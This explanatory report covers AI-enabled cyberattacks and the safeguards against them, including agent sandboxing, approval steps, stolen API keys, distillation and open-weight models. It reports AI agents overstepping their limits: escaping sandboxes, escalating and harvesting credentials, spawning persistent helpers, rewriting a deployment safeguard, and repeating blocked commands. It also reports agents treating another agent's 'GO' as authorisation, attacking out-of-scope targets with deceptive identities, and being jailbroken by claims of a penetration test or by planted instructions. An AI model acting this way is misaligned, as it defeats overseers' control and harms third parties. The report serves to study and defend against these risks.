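A provider often can't tell at first which of these it is dealing with, but it can still pause the agent, keep the records and contact the account holder. If Harrow's backup agent turns out to have scanned a supplier's network by mistake, Harrow loses a few hours to the pause, and the IT manager can explain what the agent was supposed to be doing.

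## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

Monitoring helps only if someone or something recognises misbehaviour in time. If Harrow Freight's backup agent has no connection to a supplier's network, it can't scan that network even when nobody is watching. Limits like this protect Harrow if its own agent misbehaves or an outsider hijacks it, because Harrow wants them in place. A malicious user doesn't want such limits and can remove any they control.

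### One repair under six limits

Suppose Harrow's tracking website shows every delivery date a day late, and the IT manager asks a coding agent to fix it.

The agent works in an isolated environment, here a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). The virtual machine holds a copy of the website's code and a test database of invented customers. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, Harrow loses only a copy.

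Isolation depends on software, which has flaws. OpenAI tested whether its models could break 22 programs of the kinds its internal systems use, including some that filter outgoing traffic. GPT-6 Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI surrounds such programs with further barriers, but a company that relied on a single barrier would have no other protection if a model broke it.

The agent needs to install a software package, so the manager lets it download from one package library and blocks all other connections. A hijacked agent can't send Harrow's code to a stranger's server. The remaining weak point is the permitted connection. In July, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through the service that supplied their software.

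To test its repair, the agent gets a key that can only read the test database and expires after an hour, so anyone who steals it gains little. OpenAI had been less careful with its software service, where many research agents shared one credential. In June, agents used a flaw to turn that credential into an administrator's. After OpenAI rebuilt the service, agents got it to issue them access tokens that lasted a year.

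Limiting an agent's credentials is also less useful if the agent can find broader ones. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages, without asking permission. Astra received fewer flags overall than Sol in this simulation, but more for searching for credentials.

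When the repair is ready, the harness holds it until the manager approves the change to the live website. A manager who sees that the agent has also rewritten the login page can refuse. OpenAI tested a weaker form of approval, in which instructions tell the model when to ask. On simulated office tasks designed to cause mistakes, the instructions reduced Sol's rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent, because Astra already made few such mistakes.

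People soon tire of approving every step. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an option called auto-review, in which a second model reviews the riskier commands instead. When it blocks a command, the agent receives an instruction not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around such a block in 5 percent of test runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, while Astra never did.

Approval must also come from someone entitled to give it. During the July attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, another agent then posted "GO" on the agents' message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Harrow's harness should accept approval only through a channel that neither the agent nor anyone who hijacks it can write to.

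The manager also writes down the scope of the job, which says that the agent should correct the dates and leave customer accounts and other companies' systems alone. A written scope can rule out actions that the technical limits allow. For example, the agent has to be able to edit the website's code, which includes the login page, but the scope covers only the dates. The scope works only if the agent understands and obeys it.

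Finally, the manager needs a way to shut down the agent from outside its environment. Ending the agent's loop may not be enough, because the agent could have created an account or scheduled another program. In OpenAI's simulation, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. The helper would keep running even if Astra were stopped. In July, OpenAI had trouble finding everything it needed to shut down. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but OpenAI found and shut down another version on July 29.

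### Who controls the limits

A criminal who runs the harness on their own computer can delete the approval step, remove the network restrictions, give the agent stolen credentials and name Harrow as the target in its scope. Any sandbox on that computer protects only the criminal. GTG-1002 built its own harness, so it decided when a person had to approve a step.

The provider keeps more control when the agent runs on the provider's computers.

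| Limit | Agent on the user's own machine | Agent in an environment the provider runs |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The user can remove it | The provider can enforce it |
| Network access | The user can open it | The provider can restrict it, but may let users choose destinations |
| Credentials | The user can supply stolen ones | The user can still supply stolen ones |
| Approval | The user can remove it or approve everything | The user can still approve everything |
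| Written scope | The user writes it | The user writes the task, and the provider can add its own rules |
| Stopping | The provider can stop answering requests | The provider can also shut down the environment |

Network limits in a provider's environment can prevent an agent from scanning thousands of companies. They are less useful for protecting Harrow's website, which has to be open to the public. If the provider lets an agent browse freely, the agent can reach it as easily as any customer can.

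The provider's power to stop an agent also depends on the product. OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned actions can automatically pause or end a conversation with Astra. In some products, the user then sees an explanation and can resume the conversation. This makes sense for an honest user, who is the best judge of what the agent was supposed to do, but a malicious user would resume it too. OpenAI keeps monitoring resumed conversations, and users of its programming interface can't resume a conversation once it has been stopped.

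Some customers' software sends each request with no identifier linking it to earlier ones. OpenAI still monitors these requests and can send alerts about them, but it can't automatically pause the task because it has no continuous conversation to pause.

### The hundredfold reduction

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model breaks into systems outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. The company compared the short, generic instructions it gives research models with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's request) from its commercial products. With the commercial set-up, the tendency to break into other systems could fall to less than 1 percent of its original level.

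The same model can therefore behave very differently depending on the software and instructions around it. This supports OpenAI's view that its customers' agents are much less likely to do what its research agents did in July. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says only that the tendency "can" fall this far, so the figure may not be typical. It also attributes the result to the Codex harness in one published passage and to the ChatGPT harness in others.

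OpenAI has not separated the effect of the harness from that of the Codex system prompt, which encourages the model to stay within bounds. If that encouragement produced most of the reduction, a user who writes their own system prompt could remove it by accident or on purpose. Nobody in the test asked the model to attack the other systems, so the test doesn't show whether the same set-up would stop a model from helping a criminal who did.

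The hundredfold figure also doesn't show how often the model still misbehaved. OpenAI reports a test for Astra in which it planted a vulnerable service next to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Sol, without its usual safeguards and at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4 percent of runs. If a hundredfold reduction applied to that rate, Sol would still attack in about 0.55 percent of runs, or one in 180. A company running 10,000 agents on such tasks should then expect about 55 attacks. Harrow's single agent, working on delivery dates, would pose a much smaller risk.

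### The scope test on Astra

Astra never attacked the planted service. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that had a less reassuring result.

The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which previous attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the result of every command, so Astra could not reach any real system. The institute looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra wrote malicious code for open-source projects unrelated to its exercise. It also invented identities to deceive the developers and made legitimate contributions to win their trust.

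When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so despite the restriction in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 percent). The clearer wording made the behaviour about 30 times rarer.

In a group of runs likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning mentioned scope in every one the institute checked, so it had not simply overlooked the question. It tried to ask the user for permission 81 percent of the time. But it went ahead 27 percent of the time after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after recognising that they were automated. A harness that automatically tells a waiting agent to continue could undo an approval step in the same way.

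Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they aren't real, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on a real network. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results, but other developers' models have attacked real systems after wrongly deciding that those systems were simulated.

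UK AISI also found that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's planted-service test had suggested the opposite, since Sol attacked in more than half of its runs and Astra in none. The two tests used different targets, and a model that leaves a nearby server alone may still attack a stranger's software project. Harrow can't infer from either result that an agent will follow Harrow's written limits.

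The institute had already seen written limits on what agents could attack fail on the real internet, in the July exercises where Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations. OpenAI reports that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. UK AISI reports that Sol also exceeded that scope in one of its 35 runs, and that the institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. IT Brief UK reports that the institute is now tightening internet access and reviewing its tests so that containment doesn't depend on a model behaving well.

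### OpenAI's new isolation and stopping rules

OpenAI also decided to rely less on its models' restraint. In *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, Maundrill (2026) reports that work on Astra was still paused on August 18, pending a move to a more secure set-up.

OpenAI's August 26 technical report describes that set-up. High-risk code written by models must run inside a virtual machine. Separate sets of network controls surround the virtual machine and the wider group of computers. The riskiest work gets no internet access, either directly or through another service. If a task needs web pages, the agent may use only a tightly controlled service that stores copies of them. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, because the escape in July went through one of them.

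The company designed these layers assuming that agents will break some of them. An agent that escapes its virtual machine should still face the outer network controls. This works only if the layers don't share a weakness. If two firewalls use the same administrator password, for example, an agent that finds it can get through both.

OpenAI has also set time limits for stopping an agent. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could continue for an hour after detection. In August OpenAI was still building tools to halt every test of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if the staff on call don't respond.

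The company also now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses one cause of the July attack more directly than a stronger sandbox would, but it again relies on the model's behaviour.

An operator's limits can also fail if the agent is able to edit them. In another of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed version of the code. A safeguard allowed only the main version, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to permit an exception and tried again. OpenAI's new rules include controls that prevent agents from changing their own network restrictions. Harrow can do the same on a small scale by keeping the agent's network rules and approval settings outside the virtual machine, under an account the agent can't use.

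## Stolen accounts, copied models and open-weight models

An attacker who controls the harness still needs a model, and the provider of a commercial model can refuse requests, check identities and close accounts. The attacker can avoid these safeguards without a jailbreak by using access stolen from a customer, using a model trained to copy a stronger one, or downloading an open-weight model and running it privately.

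### Stolen access keys

Suppose Harrow Freight's tracking website has a chat assistant that runs on a commercial model. When a customer asks about a delivery, the website sends the question to the model's provider along with an API key, a long string of characters that identifies Harrow's account. A program sends these requests at all hours, so nobody is there to type a password or touch a security key. Anyone who copies the API key can usually send requests as Harrow.

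Programmers often leave such keys by accident in published code, phone apps and websites, where thieves find them with scanning programs. Anthropic lists three things a thief gains. The thief can resell the key, or use it to get computing power at the owner's expense, which adds up over a long attack. In tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a single long attempt to break through a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. The key also hides the thief, because the attack appears in the provider's records under the name of Harrow, a real customer that has already passed any identity check.

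The lone hacktivist who attacked 42 organisations in the spring of 2026 used only stolen keys for a month. The attacker wrote a program that searched publicly shared software for exposed keys, tested them and rotated among those that worked. The rotation mixed the attacker's requests with those of the keys' owners, which makes a sudden change in any one account harder to spot.

The attacker targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The attacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, and some of them included people's political opinions. The attacker then combined stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and built a search service on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. The attacker did all of this with AI billed to other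 people's accounts.

### The attempt to reach a pre-release model

A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic labels GTG-50020 previously stole from hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. In 2026 the criminal began targeting the AI industry. They planted instructions in one AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox that made it reveal the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The criminal's system automatically switched to the stolen keys and continued attacking the vendor, so the vendor paid for part of the attack.

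The criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies, with the stated goal of getting access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes, and according to Anthropic all of them failed.

The choice of targets was sensible, though, because a developer that withholds a model from the public still shares it with outside testers and selected partners. Any of them may protect its keys less well than the developer protects the model. Anthropic reports that other groups also look for restricted models through vendors, evaluators and members of trusted-access programmes, but it can only count the attempts it has recognised.

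### The resale market

Many thieves sell the keys they steal instead of using them. The buyers are brokers, who supply resellers offering cheap access to leading models. A reseller passes its customers' requests through stolen keys, replacing each key when its allowance runs out. Its customers may be attackers, people in countries where the provider offers no service, or developers who think the discount is legitimate.

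Some of these shops defraud their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold access to "Claude" that actually connected customers to a different model. Its software also stole their real Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers. In another scheme, the malicious software stayed on the victim's computer and collected each new login, so replacing a stolen key didn't help until the victim removed the software.

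Resale of access makes bans less effective. If a provider closes an account that a reseller was using, the reseller moves its customers to another key, and the provider may never learn which customer was the attacker.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many tasks, records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to companies doing it covertly and at scale with someone else's model.

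Since February 2026 it has accused seven Chinese companies of this and published figures for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
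| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic considers fraudulent. That is about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds. A busy programmer's agent can produce that many, so no single account had to look unusual. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another pool, parts of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

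Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and kept the exchanges for training. One DeepSeek customer was handling data from a Russian defence agency and unknowingly exposed working database credentials to an American company.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). Three US security agencies made a similar accusation on September 8 against six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Distillation is standard,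 but that doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts. Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much any model improved.

A copied model may lack the safeguards of the stronger original. Classifiers and account checks are separate systems, so a model trained on Claude's answers does not acquire them. It could learn to refuse from Claude's refusals, but a developer who wants only the useful answers can delete the refusals before training. General reasoning skill does carry over. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model could help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either.

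Blocking hacking requests still makes a model harder to copy. Before releasing its model GLM-5.3, Zhipu built hacking puzzles from public records of vulnerabilities and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu gave up. It switched to another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers, expressly because it judged both models' safeguards to be weaker. Fable's classifiers were therefore effective against a well-funded opponent, but Zhipu could get what it wanted from a competing model.

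### How far behind open-weight models are

Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model in August 2026. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it without Zhipu's involvement.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, reports the newest measurement of GLM-5.3's cyber ability. It ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months for two older open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened since July.

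*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), places GLM-5.3 closer to the frontier than Barry does. It compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits by themselves. If Barry's gap is counted back from August, GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both assessments could be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often.

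A model with a low average score can also be dangerous. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and in a separate test of 41 browser vulnerabilities it never produced an exploit that took full control. But it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. If every attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who made 20 would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A real company might notice the failed attempts, though, because it would have defenders, which the simulated company lacked.

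Closed models have since improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both Astra models broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, so a comparable open-weight model would arrive in March or April 2027 if the gap is six to seven months. That date is a rough guess, and AISI warned in July that the past gap could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the largest recent jumps.

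### Why refusals in downloaded weights are weak

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks at first, but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

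Training Zhipu's or DeepSeek's models to refuse more firmly would not help much. Refusal training adjusts a model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again until the model complies. They can also run the model without any classifier and experiment for as long as they like, since nobody is watching for repeated attempts and they have no account to lose.

The developer of an open-weight model also can't correct a mistake after release. When Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could shut the model off and train a new classifier. If someone finds a worse problem in GLM-5.3, Zhipu can publish an improved version, but every copy of the old one will still work.

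### Open-weight models in real attacks

On August 13, 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that attackers abroad had used AI against government agencies in July. Dream, an Israeli security company, had found about 1,400 working files belonging to the attackers. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the files record 12 waves of attacks over about four days, with up to eight agents working at once. The agents mapped 21 government systems, got into 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then scanned suppliers, energy companies and a nuclear safety agency. They also discarded seven of their own false findings, a task GTG-1002's operators had to do themselves.

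Dream thinks people steered very little of the hacking campaign. The ministry says the attackers used both conventional hacking and AI agents, and that the agencies "handled" the incident, according to CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). Neither Dream nor the ministry has said who the attackers were, though experts suspect a group based in China.

It is also not certain that the attackers used open-weight models. They built their harness from two open-source agent platforms, Hermes and OpenClaw, but an open-source harness can also run a commercial model. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the models were open-source too, whereas Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* mentions only open-source harnesses. The models refused some steps at first, but complied after the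 operators described the operation as an authorised penetration test, as GTG-1002 had done with Claude.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, has firmer evidence of which model was used in another case. It recovered records of a May 7, 2026, session in which an attacker ran a DeepSeek model in the Hermes harness. The team found no human input after the initial task. The records don't prove that the attacker had a private copy, because DeepSeek also offers its models as an online service, where it could in principle monitor their use.

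OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) makes the much broader claim that Chinese hackers more than doubled their attacks by using DeepSeek. The page is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and gives no method for counting the attacks, so the figure deserves little weight.

Better figures will be hard to get. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. If so, Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts probably understates what the most capable attackers do, and its later studies could show misuse falling when it has only moved elsewhere.

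### The dispute over openness

Restricting access to a model with powerful hacking abilities still gives defenders a head start, as with Project Glasswing, but that head start ends for good once someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. By June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were urging organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes their warning to mean that nobody can now keep such abilities to well-meaning users, which goes a little too far given that head start.

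Supporters of openness reply that defenders need tools nobody can take away. A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, adapt it, and keep its data private, and no provider can change or withdraw it. Customers who depended on Fable 5 lost it for more than two weeks in June. *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model when commercial ones refused to analyse an attack on the company. A hospital in a country that OpenAI considers too risky for Daybreak can still download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for weaknesses in its own network.

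Open-weight models are also cheap, which helps criminals as much as it helps small firms like Harrow's penetration tester. AISI's simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Opus models.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of disaster. But a wave of critical flaws followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive period of forced repairs.

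Lambert's best point is that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Someone with a browser exploit, for example, still has to get victims to visit a malicious page. The lack of a visible disaster is weaker evidence, because a month is a short time and spies try not to be noticed. But it counts against the most alarming predictions, such as that public services would collapse as soon as criminals had a model like Mythos. Open-weight models could even help defenders on balance if defenders can repair flaws about as fast as AI finds them, but at present repair is slower.

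### Protecting keys, checks by hosting companies and faster repair

Anthropic advises companies to protect AI keys as carefully as the credentials for their most important systems, and to buy access only through authorised channels. Harrow should keep its key on its own server, out of the code that visitors' browsers download, and give each agent a separate key so that it can cancel one without stopping the others. A spending limit makes a stolen key less valuable. With a limit of $500 a month, a thief could pay for only five of AISI's $85 attempts each month. Providers can ask for proof of identity when an account starts to behave like a reseller's, as Anthropic now does.

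Protecting keys doesn't prevent misuse of open-weight models, but most people would have to rent computing power to run the largest ones. The company that rents it out could carry out some of the checks that the developer can't. A company that runs the model itself and takes requests from customers can use classifiers, keep records and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. A company that only rents out machines can check who is paying but may know very little about what they run.

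Such checks would mainly stop attackers with little money or patience. One careless hosting company anywhere could serve the customers that others turn away, and an intelligence service can buy its own machines. Stricter checks would also take away some of the privacy that draws honest users to open-weight models.

Fixing software flaws helps against every attacker, whichever model they use, but it has to happen faster than it does now. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used about $1,000 of computing to work out the flaws and build an attack that could read the files of anyone who visited a malicious page. The attack worked against six recent versions of Firefox.

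Harrow would have been exposed even if it had installed every update within an hour of release, because no update existed yet. Only the software's maker can prevent that exposure, by releasing a fix as soon as the flaw becomes public or by keeping the details private until the fix is ready. Harrow's habit of installing updates on Fridays adds as much as a week to the exposure.

Victims can make other fixes on their own. The attack on Taiwan used familiar weaknesses, such as predictable passwords and test features left switched on. Of the 85 accounts the agents got into, 84 gave access to internal systems without any further check. A second login step, such as a physical security key, might have stopped the agents there.

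## How much risk the measures remove together

Refusals, classifiers, identity checks, monitoring, limits on agents and faster repair often act on the same attacks, so adding up their separate success rates would overstate what they achieve. A simple way to combine them is to write the expected harm from attacks over a year as a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

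Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals with AI agents make 1,000 attempts a year on companies like Harrow Freight, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. Halving any one factor halves the harm, and halving all three reduces it to an eighth, or $1.25 million.

Identity checks and account closures mainly reduce the number of attempts. Refusals, classifiers, and the victim's own patches and second login steps reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. Early warnings to victims and monitoring that interrupts an agent partway through a theft reduce the harm from each successful attack. Limits on an honest company's own agent reduce both the number of attempts that nobody ordered and the harm each one can do.

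The factors also affect one another. For example, an attacker who can make only a few attempts may choose richer victims, which raises the harm per success.

### When attackers switch models

A provider's statistics usually cover only its own models, but a blocked attacker can try another one. Suppose 100 attackers each attempt one equally harmful attack, and all would succeed if the model had no safeguards. The safeguards stop 90 of them, but 60 percent of those (54) switch to another model, where half (27) succeed. The safeguards miss the other 10, so 37 attacks succeed in total. The provider has stopped 90 percent of the attacks on its model, but total harm has fallen by only 63 percent.

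The result depends heavily on how good the substitute is:

| Effectiveness of the substitute | Attacks that succeed | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 90% |
| 10% | 15.4 | 84.6% |
| 50% | 37 | 63% |
| 75% | 50.5 | 49.5% |
| 100% | 64 | 36% |

Even with a perfect substitute, the safeguards would remove some of the harm, because 40 percent of the blocked attackers give up. But more of them would probably switch if the substitute were better. If 90 percent switched to a model that was 90 percent as effective, about 83 attacks would succeed, and the safeguards would remove only 17 percent of the harm.

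Better safeguards on the first model also have a limited effect. If they stopped 99 attacks instead of 90, about 31 would still succeed, nearly all through the substitute. Halving the substitute's effectiveness instead would leave about 24. A provider that protects its best model carefully should therefore protect its second-best model too.

Substitutes can improve quickly. Between June and September, the success rate of Anthropic's Opus models in the Firefox test rose from about a tenth of Mythos's to about half. An attacker would still have to get past the Opus models' safeguards, but that obstacle hardly exists for open-weight models, which are around half a year behind.

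### Published estimates of the risk

AI developers mostly don't base their safety policies on calculations like these. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a risk threshold would measure the danger directly, but future risk is too uncertain to estimate reliably. Most developers therefore set capability thresholds. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that a capability threshold can't show how much a safeguard reduces risk.

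Their own model, developed in work led by the non-profit SaferAI, has almost the same form as the one above, except that it splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. It covers nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, and the steps are ATT&CK's tactics.

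The team first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, mainly from historical data. It then asked how the factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts answered this question. They gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed one another's reasoning and answered again. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so the team had a language model simulate five invented experts to produce those estimates. The team then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to produce a range for the total harm.

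With the best models of autumn 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for ransomware attacks on large companies and for espionage by leading states. The invented experts had argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but the fall may be partly an artefact because the language model often gave narrower ranges than the historical baseline. Narrower ranges lower the average when the baseline includes rare, very costly attacks. In the small-company scenario, which human experts also assessed, their estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

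Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Comparisons between scenarios may be more useful, though they are tentative too. AI increased the number of attackers who target small companies but hardly changed the number who target large ones, which is bad for Harrow.

The risk model leaves out defenders' reactions. It also leaves out safeguards, because it assumes that attackers can use an AI model's full capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the capability. This factor would have to cover every AI model that has the capability, because attackers can switch between them. In the switching example, only 10 percent of attackers get past the protected model's safeguards, but 37 percent succeed.

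In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked what safeguards would achieve. A worm is malware that spreads from one computer to another by itself. They estimate that two worms in 2017 caused heavy damage, about $1 billion from WannaCry and $10 billion from NotPetya. Both used exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency. Exploits of this quality work on very common software, need no action from the user and give the attacker extensive control. Halstead and Righetti asked how the risk would change if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work.

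Between July 2025 and January 2026, 17 to 21 security experts and forecasters with strong track records answered each round of a survey. The survey's risk model multiplies attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage. It implies that such AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage, but the top of each 90 percent interval is 10 to 100 times the bottom. When asked directly, the median expert gave a 41 percent chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 if such AI existed, 3.5 times the chance without it. The median forecaster gave a 15 percent chance, three times the chance without it.

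Some of the survey answers look too high. Even without further progress in AI, the median respondents expected worms to cause $10 billion to $15 billion in damage a year, at least ten times the historical average. Halstead and Righetti find this implausible themselves and put more weight on their other estimates.

The respondents also compared publishing such a model's weights without safeguards to two alternatives. One was to keep the weights private and add refusals and protection against jailbreaks. The other was to give selected defenders four months of unrestricted access before publishing the weights. The median respondent expected both alternatives to reduce the risk, but people disagreed widely about how much. They thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and several doubted that defenders could fix enough in four months. These answers come closer than Murray's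 model to an estimate of what safeguards achieve, but they are the opinions of about 20 people on a hypothetical AI model.

Halstead and Righetti also explain why a delay can be valuable. They expect the danger to rise in the first weeks and months after a release, while users are still installing patches. Defenders may start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as AI-checked software replaces older versions. If safeguards keep a capability from most attackers for half a year, until open-weight models catch up, they could prevent a good deal of harm. But software makers need access to the stronger model during that time to check their software.

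### What trials of uplift have measured

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) measured the chance of success instead of relying on expert estimates. The research organisation RAND ran the randomised trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. It gave 157 people three simulated attacks to carry out and let half the participants use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

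On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical skills. Most of the trial's differences were small enough to be due to chance. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the early questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them finish.

Half of the AI users in the trial had requests refused, and 40 percent of those people needed at least three follow-ups. The refusals slowed them down, but the trial compared people with and without AI, so it doesn't show how much more the AI users would have achieved if the models had never refused.

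These results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the original trial had eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that required no hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

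The retest had no control group, but one would have added little for challenges that people had almost never completed. The result also matters for the switching example, because Opus 4.6 was the kind of generally available model that an attacker blocked on Fable could use instead. For attacks of this difficulty, it would be a nearly perfect substitute. The chance of success against a real company would be lower than in the test, where nobody was defending the systems.

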